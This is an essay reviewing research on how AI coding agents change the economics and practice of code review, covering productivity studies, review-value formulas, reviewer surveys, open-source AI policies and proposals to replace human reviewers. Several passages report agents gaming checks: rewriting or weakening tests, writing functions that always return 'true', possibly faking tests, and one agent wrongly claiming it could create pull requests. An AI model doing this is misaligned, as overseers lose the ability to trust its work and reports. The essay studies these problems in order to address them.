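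The drop from 180% to 30% is still not quite a like-for-like comparison, because the 30% includes no separate estimate for autonomous agents, which cannot publish a release themselves. For interactive agents alone, the estimate still drops, from 109% to 20%. The release estimates also cover only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. The percentages are averages over individuals, many of whom committed code less than once a week. For the most active quarter of developers, the three tools raised commits by 21%, 62% and 7%.

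Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks in the later stages. Developers may also have used the tools for less useful code, as task substitution predicts. Releases are also an imprecise measure, because a team that publishes monthly may keep its schedule and put more into each version. The study shows that large gains in coding led to much smaller gains in shipped software, but it doesn't show that review was the stage that held developers back.

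Osmani finds a similar gap in data from the analytics company GitClear. Developers who use AI daily produce about four times as much code as non-users, but only about 12% more than they did a year earlier. He reads this as four times the code for a tenth more value. But the two figures come from different comparisons, and the first is partly because stronger developers use AI more.

### What an elasticity of 0.25 implies

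Demirer and colleagues also estimated how poorly code substitutes for the human effort that follows it, measured by the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0, the inputs combine in fixed proportions, like car bodies and steering wheels. At an infinite elasticity, either input can replace the other at a constant rate. The square-root formulas that METR and Kwa used to value an engineer's work have an elasticity of exactly 1. Below 1, every input is essential, so output has a ceiling however much code the AI writes. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity below 1 between tasks in their model of the US economy.

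In Demirer and colleagues' model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A while human effort stays the same, this stage's output grows by a factor

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity, and θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the previous stage's output rises by 1%. The values θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 best matched the results for autocomplete, which were used for the fit because autocomplete affects only the first stage. Given a 228% increase in lines of code, these values predict gains of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the next five stages. The measured gains were 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%.

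The fit is close, but it covers only five numbers and the tools of 2022. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized and the exercise suggestive. When they applied the same values to interactive agents, the predicted gains in files, commits and pull requests were about two-thirds too low. They infer that agents help directly with the later stages. Alternatively, an agent's code may replace human effort better than autocomplete's did, which would mean the elasticity is now higher than 0.25. The model also assumes that AI output is worth nothing until someone reviews it, so it cannot be evidence for that part of premise 2.

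The 0.25 covers all human effort after the code is written, including review, fitting changes together, deciding what to ship, and publishing it. Demirer's similarly broad advice to companies, as MIT Sloan reports it, is to make teams smaller and move resources to merging, releasing and maintaining software.

As an illustration, suppose a team's output Y depends on AI input A and human effort H with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.25:

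Y = (0.5A⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3)

AI input and human effort both start at 1, so output is 1. AI input then rises 2.8-fold, as commits did in the study, while human effort stays the same. Output rises about 24%, to (0.5/21.95 + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24. Even unlimited AI input would raise it by only 26%. The marginal value of human effort is 0.5(Y/H)⁴, where Y is output and H is human effort. It rises from 0.5 to about 1.19, or 2.4-fold, while the marginal value of AI input falls to about 4% of its starting value.

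The size of the effect depends on the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Gain in output when AI input rises 2.8-fold | Marginal value of human effort, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24% | 2.4 times |
| 0.5 | 47% | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 67% | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 79% | 1.3 times |
| Unlimited | 90% | unchanged |

Human effort does not lose value in any row because the formula lets AI add only to A. The result changes if AI can also do the work that H stands for. Suppose H is checking and an automated reviewer is exactly as good as a human one. If automated review raises the total amount of checking 2.8-fold, matching the growth in code, one more human hour is worth the same as at the start. If it raises the total fourfold, the hour is worth about 0.4 times its starting value.

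The illustration supports the argument only if premise 3 is true. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes the same objection to Jones's forecasts for the whole economy, arguing that the elasticity stops mattering once AI automates the weak links. Premise 3 could also fail even if people remain the better checkers. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that a firm can sensibly give AI a step that people do better if the step belongs to a chain that AI carries out without interruption.

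### Whether demand grows

An hour of review can produce more software and still earn less money if the price of software falls far enough. In the illustration, the price would have to fall by 58% to cancel the 2.4-fold gain, which happens only if buyers barely respond to lower prices. In this model, human effort earns more money as long as a 1% fall in price increases software purchases by more than 0.25%. This threshold equals the elasticity of substitution, so the harder human effort is to replace, the less demand has to grow for the argument to hold.

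Consumer apps may not pass even this low threshold. Demirer, Musolff and Yang counted new apps in four marketplaces up to mid-2026. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps in Google's Play Store recovered modestly from a long decline, and growth did not accelerate on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

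But total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were flat on the Apple and Google stores from 2024 to 2025, and continued an earlier decline on Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or people had no more time and attention to give to apps. These data are consistent with both explanations.

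These results count against premise 4 for consumer software, where many apps are free and users have limited time. The study does not cover software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies. Premise 4 is plausible for this kind of software, because a company with a long list of things to fix may want several times as much software if it costs less, but nobody has yet measured this well.

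### When unchecked code is good enough

The argument so far has treated all code alike, which is the main weakness of premise 2. *Code Is Cheap*, a blog post by the programmer 7ynk3r (2025), argues that people can rewrite most code from scratch, so fixing a mistake often takes less work than reviewing everything. If a team generated 50 endpoints, the addresses through which other programs use its software, 7ynk3r would have AI agents check all 50 and people read only the five that matter most, such as those that handle payments and logins.

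Osmani similarly thinks that a solo developer with no users can justify leaving almost all review to AI, provided the tests are real. He would base the amount of human review on a change's "blast radius" (how much harm it would do if it broke), how long the code will last, and how many people need to understand it.

In *Party of One for Code Review!*, the programmer Kent Beck, who works alone with an agent, says that the economics of traditional review "break completely" because no colleague has time to read what he produces. Yet he thinks two purposes of review may now matter more: checking that the code does what he asked for, and noticing when its structure is getting tangled, because the agent then starts to make mistakes too. An automated review company sponsored the newsletter, and Beck was trying out its product. If he is right, though, code that was good enough when it was merged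 can make every later change harder.

### What a single review is worth

A team can decide case by case with a simple formula:

value of a review = (chance of a serious defect × share of such defects the reviewer catches × loss if one gets through) − cost of the reviewer's time

In an invented example, a routine change has a 2% chance of a serious defect that would cost $20,000. A reviewer who catches 40% of such defects spends half an hour on the change, enough to read about 100 lines at the recommended speed. At $120 an hour, that time costs $60. The review prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.4 × $20,000 = $160, for a net gain of $100. If automated checks run first and remove three quarters of the defects, the chance of a defect falls to 0.5%, and the same review produces a net loss of $20. In a change to the payment system, a defect might instead cost $500,000.

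| Change | Chance of a serious defect | Loss if it gets through | Expected loss the review prevents | Value after $60 of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, no automated checks | 2% | $20,000 | $160 | $100 |
| Routine, after automated checks | 0.5% | $20,000 | $40 | −$20 |
| Risky, no automated checks | 2% | $500,000 | $4,000 | $3,940 |
| Risky, after automated checks | 0.5% | $500,000 | $1,000 | $940 |

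Review can therefore stop being worthwhile on routine changes while remaining worthwhile on risky ones. Even on risky changes it is worth less than before, but $940 for half an hour's work is still a very good return. After the automated checks, a review pays for itself only if a defect would cost more than $30,000, compared with $7,500 without the checks.

Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* that as agents catch more defects, a human comment is worth less while its cost stays the same, and that for most changes it is already not worth the cost. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code regulated by law. The formula also shows the value of human review falling as automated checks catch more defects. Whether review is already not worth its cost for most changes depends on numbers his paper does not supply, since it contains no new measurements. In the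 routine example, human review is no longer worth its cost once automated checks remove more than 62.5% of serious defects.

The formula leaves out false alarms, which waste the author's time and lower the value of a review. It also leaves out what the reviewer learns and any harm to the code's structure, which are reasons to review more. It assumes that the reviewer still catches 40% of the defects after the automated checks have removed the easier ones. If he catches only 10% of the rest, reviewing the risky change earns $190.

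The loss in the formula also depends on who bears it. If a payment defect costs customers $475,000 and the company only $25,000, review saves the company an expected $50, less than the $60 of time it takes. The company therefore skips a review that would have had a net benefit of $940 for it and its customers combined. Catalini and colleagues expect this to become common as agents improve, because deploying unverified work will be profitable for each firm while much of the risk falls on others. They recommend liability rules that make firms pay for such losses.

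A team that reviews only its risky changes also has to identify them before anyone has read them closely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends automated monitoring that directs people to the cases that need judgment and leaves the decision to a named person. Osmani already has agents sort his incoming pull requests by risk, then spends a few minutes on each one they rate as safe and much longer on the risky ones. Checking the safe ones may be worthwhile. With the numbers above, a full review of every change sorted as routine pays for itself if more than about one in 48 of them is really a $500,000 risk.

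## What it takes to review code written by AI

By the calculation above, a reviewer needs half an hour for 100 lines, whoever wrote them. Much of that time goes to working out what a change is for and what else it touches, which is why the programmers Bacchelli and Bird studied were slower in unfamiliar files. An author who knows her change can shorten this work by explaining it, but she can't do that if an agent wrote the code and she has barely read it.

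Newman and colleagues give the fullest account of how reviewers experience this. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others. All worked at one large multinational software company. The paper leaves the company unnamed, but all four researchers worked at Microsoft at the time. The survey ran from 29 July to 21 August 2026 and went to a random sample of people who had recently commented on a pull request. Only 9% responded and 6% finished, and people who find review a burden may have been more likely to answer. Only people who had worked before AI assistance were asked what had changed, and each of them saw only some of those questions, so most of the questions got about 240 to 320 answers. The answers are perceptions, and the researchers did not time reviews or count defects.

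Most respondents (71%) agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Some interviewees said that AI tools now remove the simple errors before a person reads the code, which leaves more time for design. Others said they had so much to read that they no longer looked at the details. The 71% therefore includes both people whose reviews got better and people whose reviews got shallower. Reviewers also spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem (56% agreed, 15% disagreed), and code authors discuss designs with them less in advance (44% agreed, 20% disagreed). Disagreements that a short conversation used to settle may now surface only when the reviewer reads the finished change.

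| Problem | Meet it at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| A less thorough review than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Extra time spent understanding a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The author could not explain or justify the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
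| Subtly incorrect code | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Code that duplicates an existing function | 27% | 39% | 26% |
| Too little evidence of testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The author's revisions ignored the reviewer's comments | 14% | 24% | 31% |

Nearly half the respondents said pull request descriptions lack context less often than they used to, and on balance respondents said testing had not got worse. Interviewees, however, complained of descriptions that leave out the reason for a change and tests that check nothing useful. Some suggested that the improvement may have come from AI increasing the number of pull requests that have a description and tests at all. Newman and colleagues point out that the interviewees were senior people with the longest review queues, and that some worked in old codebases where AI makes more mistakes.

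The survey gives more support to complaints about workload. Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. Review left 56% more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed, and 53% had less patience and focus for it, while 19% disagreed. Respondents agreed by 62% to 19% that talking to authors during review feels less like mentoring, a loss that matters most for beginners. They were split on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase (43% agreed and 38% disagreed). One interviewee had built an agent to help with reviews but hesitated to let it run unattended, because reviewing was the main way to find out what was happening in the product.

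### A fix that would have broken the mail

Another interviewee described an AI-written change to a mail product. It fixed the intended problem but would also have damaged "how everyone views mail like 99% of the time", and the team noticed only after merging it. Newman and colleagues do not include the code or say whether the change had passed its tests or whether any customer saw the damage.

Even a careful reader can miss such a fault. Suppose an email program shows a blank message whenever the message has one rare kind of attachment. The agent finds the function that prepares messages for display and makes it wait until every image and attachment has loaded. It adds a test that opens a message with the rare attachment, and the test passes. The older tests also pass, because their images are stored on the same machine and load instantly. But the reading pane, where people read nearly all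 their mail, uses the same function. Real images come over a network, so ordinary messages now stay blank for several seconds.

The reviewer sees a few correct lines and a new test. The pull request does not include the reading pane's code, because that code has not changed. To find the fault, he would have to ask what else uses this function and know that real images load slowly. A reviewer who works on the reading pane would probably ask, but one with fifteen more changes in the queue probably wouldn't.

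People introduced faults like this long before AI. The survey suggests a modest increase, with 40% seeing subtly incorrect code more often and 26% less often. Interviewees thought the risk was greatest when the author did not know that part of the codebase, for example a junior engineer or somebody from another team. Agents make it much easier to write a working fix in unfamiliar code, so there may be more cases where neither the author nor the reviewer knows about the reading pane.

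### Authors who cannot explain the change

An author who has not read the agent's work can only pass a reviewer's questions on to the agent, so the reviewer is correcting an AI through an intermediary. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees had tried this for a whole pull request, and the agent still didn't get it right. Another said, "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs".

Agents also add code that nobody requested, such as handling for a situation that never arises. The reviewer has to ask whether the author meant to include it, and one interviewee said the author often did not. If nobody asks, the team maintains the extra code for years. The interviews support this complaint about missing intent better than the survey does. In the survey, 31% said they lacked the author's reasoning more often, and 33% said less often.

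Reviewers have also lost some of the cues for how closely to read. They used to go by an author's seniority, expertise and past work, but these are little help if the author may not have looked at the code. One interviewee now gives every change "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code".

Suppose a team receives 100 changes, 80 from careful authors and 20 from careless ones. If 2% of the careful authors' changes and 20% of the careless authors' changes contain a serious defect, the reviewer should expect 1.6 serious defects in the first group and 4 in the second. If the careless authors also write sloppy descriptions, the reviewer can identify their 20 changes, read only those closely, and cover 71% of the expected defects. Once agents write all the descriptions, they look equally tidy, so the reviewer can no longer use them to pick out the careless authors' changes.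 Reading any 20 changes closely then covers 20% of the expected defects, and the reviewer would have to read 71 closely to cover as many as before.

Rahman and colleagues found signs of this in their survey. They asked how likely respondents were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests, first for changes written by people and then for changes written by AI. The share who were likely to accept was lower for AI in all eight kinds of change. It fell from 86% to 74% for tidying up, and from an already low 8% to 5% for code that controls logins and security. The largest drop, from 52% to 20%, was for refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does. Tests rarely cover everything a program does, so a reviewer who accepts a refactoring partly trusts the author not to have changed the program's behavior. These gaps probably overstate the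 effect, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation.

When judging newcomers, respondents gave more weight to what a contributor does during the review than to reputation. Professional replies to feedback were highly influential for 82% of respondents, real evidence of testing for 81%, and an active GitHub profile for only 23%. It is still difficult to answer a hard question well without understanding the change, although a contributor can now ask an agent to draft the answer too.

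### What reviewers do on GitHub

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined GitHub records of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark. Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments only from AI, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

In projects that had received pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found that people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. People were therefore not ignoring agents' code in particular, and many projects review little of anything. Some of the 61% may also have had a careful reader, because Duma and colleagues could not distinguish silent approvals, in which a person approves a change without writing a comment, from no review.

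The content of the comments did differ. Of the comments people left on agents' pull requests, 26% were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with fewer than 2% on pull requests by people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in 278,790 conversations from 300 open-source projects. When people reviewed other people's code, 31% of their opening comments asked for clarification, compared with 17% when they reviewed agents' code. The share of comments that proposed a change without a question or criticism was 12% on people's code and 33% on agents' code. Reviewers of agents' code seem to have spent less effort discussing the code with its author and more telling it what to change, which fits the loss of mentoring in the company survey.

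The best-known result of Zhong and colleagues is that conversations had 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed agents' code than when they reviewed code written by people. This result rests on a small part of the data, because AI reviewers started most of the conversations and people reviewed agents' code in only 6,519 of them. The average conversation about human-written code had 1.76 comments, so the increase is about a fifth of a comment. The count also includes the agents' own replies, and agents reply to most comments, so the reviewers may not have written more than usual.

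Some conversations run much longer than this average. In one with 16 turns, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, but later said it could not create pull requests. The reviewer complained that it should have made this clear before offering. A person who agreed to do this would normally have known whether they could.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, asked whether reviewers become more lenient as they get used to agents. They studied 11,429 reviews from seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and requests for changes halved. The median wait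 for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers look less carefully after many uneventful approvals. They rule out two other explanations, that the pull requests got smaller and that reviewers became more lenient with everyone. In the same projects, the approval rate for people's pull requests fell from 38% in January to 29% in June, when the rate for agents' pull requests was 10 percentage points higher.

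But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have improved, since all of them received updates that year. Their main argument against this is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. That proves little, because reviewers who find fewer problems will approve more code and comment less, however closely they read. To tell growing trust from growing carelessness, we would need to know how many defects got through, which the study didn't measure.

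### How much of the burden comes from AI

Weekly review time is the number of changes multiplied by the time each one takes. Suppose a reviewer used to handle 20 changes a week at 20 minutes each, for a total of 6 hours 40 minutes. With agents, 30 changes arrive each week and each takes 25 minutes, for a total of 12 and a half hours. The increase in changes alone would have raised the total to 10 hours, and the increase in time per change alone would have raised it to 8 hours 20 minutes.

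AI authorship itself mostly affects how long each change takes to review. Even if agents opened no more pull requests than people used to, reviewers would still meet subtle faults, unexplained additions and authors who cannot answer questions. Newman and colleagues list these among the problems with no counterpart in research from before AI. Slow reviews, oversized changes and changes that are hard to understand are older problems, though AI has made the size problem worse.

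The number of changes depends on managers as well as on agents. If an agent saves an engineer ten hours, her employer can let her spend some of them reading colleagues' code, or expect ten more hours of output. The doubled review load that He and colleagues found followed a target set by management, and AI took over most of the review. Some of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described similar pressure. One mentioned a need to merge three pull requests a week, and interviewees thought such numbers may count for more in performance reviews. Another said managers had not allowed for review in their expectations of what AI can do. A third said of rushed colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Reviewers also hurry because they don't like to keep a colleague waiting.

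The survey suggests that quantity is the larger cause. The clearest changes were bigger pull requests and difficulty keeping up, while respondents were more divided on whether the code had got worse. The GitHub records are consistent with this, since people take part in reviewing agents' code about as often as other code and the conversations are only slightly longer. But the survey counts respondents rather than hours spent reviewing, and it relies on their memory of how review felt before AI, which may be as unreliable as developers' estimates of their own speed. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would time reviewers on changes of equal length, some written by people and some by agents, with and without an author who had read the code first.

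At Newman and colleagues' company, 82% of respondents had used AI for reviewing. Most of the people asked thought it had made their reviews better (78%, against 4% who said worse) and faster (68%, against 11% who said slower). Yet none of four measures of AI review was associated with less difficulty keeping up with reviews, and those who used it reported slightly more difficulty. This may be because heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI review. One interviewee had written a review agent because reviews were about to fill the whole working day. The comparison is also weak because only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review at all.

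### Shifting the cost of review

People have to spend time and attention establishing that a code change is correct and wanted. The author can do part of this work before anyone else sees the code, by reading the change, testing it and explaining it. If she skips this, somebody else has to do it, usually more slowly.

Suppose the engineer with the discount code would need 15 minutes to read the agent's fix and explain in two sentences why it is in the right place. She skips this and opens the pull request, and the reviewer spends an extra 45 minutes working it out. The team loses half an hour, but she looks more productive if you count merged changes. If two reviewers each have to work it out, the team loses an hour and a quarter.

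Rahman and colleagues call the unfinished work "reviewability debt". One respondent objected to AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Of the 128 usable answers on this point, 43% described strain or frustration at work that authors had offloaded onto them. But 61% said AI use was acceptable when a person visibly understood the change and could answer for it, and 57% said they give more time and better explanations to contributors who have clearly worked on a change.

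A company can correct this if it wants to, because it pays both the author and the reviewer. An open-source project often pays neither.

In November 2025, the developer Joel Reymont proposed a change of more than 13,000 lines to the OCaml programming language. It added DWARF information, which lets a debugger match a running program to its source code. Reymont wasn't a compiler developer, but he wanted to debug OCaml programs on a Mac. In the forum thread *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, he explained that Claude Code had written most of the change over several days and OpenAI's Codex had reviewed it. He said he had not written a line himself but had "carefully shepherded" the work. He also said that he could follow the code, that all the tests passed, and that people should bring any problems to him.

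This looked less like author stewardship once people asked about the code. Some of the files listed Mark Shinwell as their author. He contributes to OxCaml, a separate version of OCaml that already has this feature, and another contributor noticed that much of the code resembled OxCaml's. When someone asked about the attribution, Reymont replied, "AI decided to do so and I didn't question it" (quoted in Stein, 2025). He had also asked an AI to compare the two codebases, and it reported substantial differences.

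Gabriel Scherer, an OCaml maintainer, closed a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request. According to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, he objected to the unclear copyright, the lack of any design discussion beforehand, the burden of maintaining the code, and the overlap with OxCaml's work. He also said that the project had long been short of reviewers and that no maintainer was willing to review it. At the recommended limit of 200 lines an hour, one person would need 65 hours to read the code once.

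Most of these objections would stand even if the code worked perfectly, as Reymont believed it did. He replied, reasonably, that every project he had approached wanted discussion and agreement before anyone submitted code, but his agents worked best when he simply told them what to build. He had spent only a few days on the code, so he could have offered it as a prototype to show that the feature was possible and start the discussion. A developer with a similar branch welcomed it roughly as a prototype, but warned that the official version would take time. Instead, Reymont asked the maintainers to merge it, which would have required weeks of their work on a feature they had not chosen to build then.

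A maintainer of a Julia package turned down an even larger change in the thread *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl*. The contributor admitted forgetting, near the end, to ask the AI whether it had faked any tests. The maintainer invited smaller changes that the contributor had read, and said that if he wanted 20,000 lines of unreviewed code from an AI, "I could do it myself." A contributor can still help a maintainer who has his own AI agent by submitting a change that someone has already checked.

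### How open-source projects respond

Some projects now refuse all outside contributions, and others are quick to ban people who send poor ones, according to ezyang (2026), who has long helped outsiders get changes into the machine-learning library PyTorch. Most projects with a written AI policy are more permissive. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure of AI use.

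LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, has a rule on AI-written code that other projects have copied. In the thread *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, a member complained about an AI-written change that had drawn more than 100 review comments, and warned that reviewers would burn out if the project welcomed both newcomers and AI code. A later proposal, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, set out the principle that contributors may not leave maintainers to validate an AI's output. Under the resulting policy, contributors may use any tool they like but must read everything it produces before asking for a review. The contributor is always the author, is fully accountable, and should be able to answer questions about the work. LLVM's reason is that new tools shift "effort from the implementor to the reviewer". webpack's *AI Usage Policy*, for a tool that packages code for websites,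 uses almost the same words. PKP, which makes publishing software for academic journals, also requires contributors to disclose AI use.

No project can check whether contributors have read the code they submit, so a dishonest contributor can ignore the rule. In practice, the rule lets maintainers close a pull request after one poor answer, without first proving that the code is wrong. When Rahman and colleagues' respondents suspect that a newcomer has sent AI output and doesn't plan to stay, 56% already ask for evidence of understanding before they review. Only 13% would close the change simply because it looked like unedited AI output.

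Stricter entry rules can keep out newcomers, whom projects need. Before AI, sending a change was a sign that someone might become a regular contributor, so LLVM's maintainers often reviewed whatever arrived. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, who found that the merge rate of one-time contributors fell about 18% below what they would have expected without AI. Some of those rejections were surely deserved, but some may have turned away people who would have stayed.

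OCaml itself did not ban AI. In a 2026 forum thread, *Rejecting AI-generated code*, a member described the project's approach as lenient and based on merit, and mentioned a core maintainer who occasionally uses AI on OCaml's tests.

Maintainers who run AI agents themselves save time writing code, but they also have to review what the agents write. *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) is one maintainer's account of doing this for CPAN, the archive of software for the Perl language. An AI bot proposed fixes but had no permission to merge them, and he says he reviewed every one, rejecting some and asking for better explanations of others. He calls himself the bottleneck "by design". Even working eight hours every day, he would have averaged about 17 minutes per change, which is enough for small fixes but not for a redesign. He has no reason to generate more code than he is willing to read,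 because he has to review it himself.

### What reviewers say helps

The developers in Newman and colleagues' survey also favoured giving the checking back to code authors. Respondents chose the two most helpful practices from those they had used or seen.

| Practice | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the intent and the decisions behind a change | 36% | 26% |
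| The team writes down its unwritten knowledge of the codebase | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be finished and passing its tests before anyone reviews it | 41% | 15% |
| Changes above a certain size are blocked | 18% | 11% |
| Training or sessions for sharing review knowledge | 12% | 10% |
| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

In a separate question about using AI for review, respondents' top choice was to run an AI review before a person looks at the change. One engineering manager asks his team to do this and checks whether they did by having an AI repeat the review. An AI review first should remove many simple faults, but an author and her agent may both miss the same problem, as they could have with the reading pane.

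The ranking favours common practices, because respondents could choose only those they had seen. Few had seen training sessions on review, but most of that group ranked them in their top two. Oversized changes were the most frequent complaint in the survey, yet only 18% of respondents had seen a team block them. Respondents rated what felt helpful, and nobody measured whether these practices caught more defects or saved time.

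Reviewers had also changed their own habits, with 57% now choosing what to concentrate on within a change, 40% sorting their queue by importance or by where they can help most, and 34% setting aside more time for review. Setting aside more time ranked about as high as choosing what to concentrate on, but reviewers can do it only if their employer counts those hours as work. Newman and colleagues recommend that companies make reviewing visible to the team and cite it in performance evaluations, so that engineers who spend time reviewing don't look less productive than those who merge more of their own code.

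## Whether AI reviewers can replace human ones

When an author runs an AI review before asking a colleague to look, the AI helps prepare the code for a human reviewer. Some engineers want to remove the human reviewer instead. If they are right that no person is needed, the argument that human review becomes more valuable as code becomes easier to produce fails, because its third premise is that people must do the checking.

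### The case for removing the human reviewer

Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, makes this case most fully in *The End of Code Review*. Besides his argument about cost, he claims that agents can already serve every purpose of review. A person usually reads only the lines that changed, while an agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history, write a fix and run the tests on it. An agent also works equally carefully at any time of day or week.

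Monperrus also argues that having agents write code while people check it is a dead end. An agent's errors are hard to spot by reading because its code looks plausible, so a reviewer with a long queue approves whatever passes the tests. The team waits for a review that gives it little protection. He would instead have a second, independent agent review the first one's work and show a person a summary. The person would step in only when the agents report uncertainty or the change is risky enough.

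The evidence on hurried and silent approvals makes the second argument plausible, though a company could also respond by giving reviewers more time. The first argument has weaker support. Monperrus cites SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix reported bugs in Python projects, where the best score rose from under 2% to over 70% by late 2025. Agents have improved since, but fixing a reported bug is different from noticing an unreported one. He also says researchers still need to compare agents and people directly on changes with known defects. Until then, he writes, claims that agents are better or worse "rest on proxy evidence", and this applies to his own claim that agents already serve every purpose at least as well as people.

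A team at StrongDM, a security infrastructure company, has gone further than Monperrus proposes. McCarthy (2026), who co-founded the team in July 2025, writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that its rules forbid people to write or review code. Willison (2026), a programmer who had seen a demonstration, compares this to a "Dark Factory", which runs with the lights off because robots don't need to see.

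The team tested the software's behavior instead of reading its code. Ordinary tests were not enough, because an agent told to pass a narrow test could write a function that always returned "true", or rewrite the test. So the team wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. An AI judge estimates what fraction of runs through these scenarios would satisfy the user. The team also built working copies of services its software depends on, such as Slack and Google Docs, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous to cause on the real services.

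This is a serious alternative to reading code. Anyone who ran the faulty email program over a slow connection would have seen that ordinary messages stayed blank. But somebody has to think to write that scenario, which takes the knowledge of the reading pane that the reviewer lacked.

It isn't cheap either. McCarthy says a team has room for improvement if it spends less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. At $120 an hour, that would pay for more than eight hours of human review. McCarthy gives no figures for defects or outages, so outsiders can't tell whether the team's software is better or worse without human review.

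### The case for keeping one

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's approach inverts how we assign responsibility for software, and that regulation is not ready for it. Organizations that publish rules for programmers mostly share this concern about responsibility, but they differ in what they ask of the responsible person.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, sets the strictest rule in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*. Every AI-written change needs a human owner, and a developer must approve it before it merges. Approval should mean that the developer has reviewed and understood the change, and AI approval is not a substitute. OWASP also warns that agents get tests to pass by deleting or weakening them, or by writing tests that expect the faulty behaviour, so tests from the agent that wrote the code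 provide no independent assurance.

Developers of Debian, a free operating system maintained by volunteers, voted on AI-written contributions in August 2026. Under Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), a ban needed a three-to-one majority over the option of doing nothing, but developers preferred doing nothing by 257 votes to 144. The winning text neither endorses nor prohibits AI. It expects contributors to understand, review and test whatever they submit, and holds them responsible for it.

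Newman and colleagues cite both OWASP and Debian as requiring human review of every pull request. This overstates Debian's rule, which asks for author stewardship, meaning that the contributor who submits the AI's work must review it. A contributor could satisfy the resolution without a second reader. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that this approach is weak because it relies on human review, which is the first thing people cut when AI gives them more code to read. The article cites an OX Security analysis of more than 300 codebases that found AI-written code no worse line for line but much greater in volume.

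GitHub, which sells AI code review, argues in its 2025 post *Code review in the age of AI* that the developer who merges the code remains accountable for what ships. It says AI can scan for typos and familiar security mistakes, but people should decide on architecture, teach colleagues and ask whether the feature should exist.

Monperrus replies that companies already let automatic checks block or release software without a named person answering for each verdict, so they could govern AI review the same way. He has a point, because someone can be responsible for a change without reading it, just as the head of a restaurant answers for every meal without tasting them all. A manager could answer for a system of scenarios and AI reviewers that she chose and checks from time to time. Accountability requires someone who loses something when the software fails and has the power to change how the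 team checks it, but that person need not read each change. If reading is necessary, it must be because people find problems that AI reviewers miss, and experiments can test whether they do.

### A company that moved its reviewing to AI

He et al. studied the best-documented case, a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company shared its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

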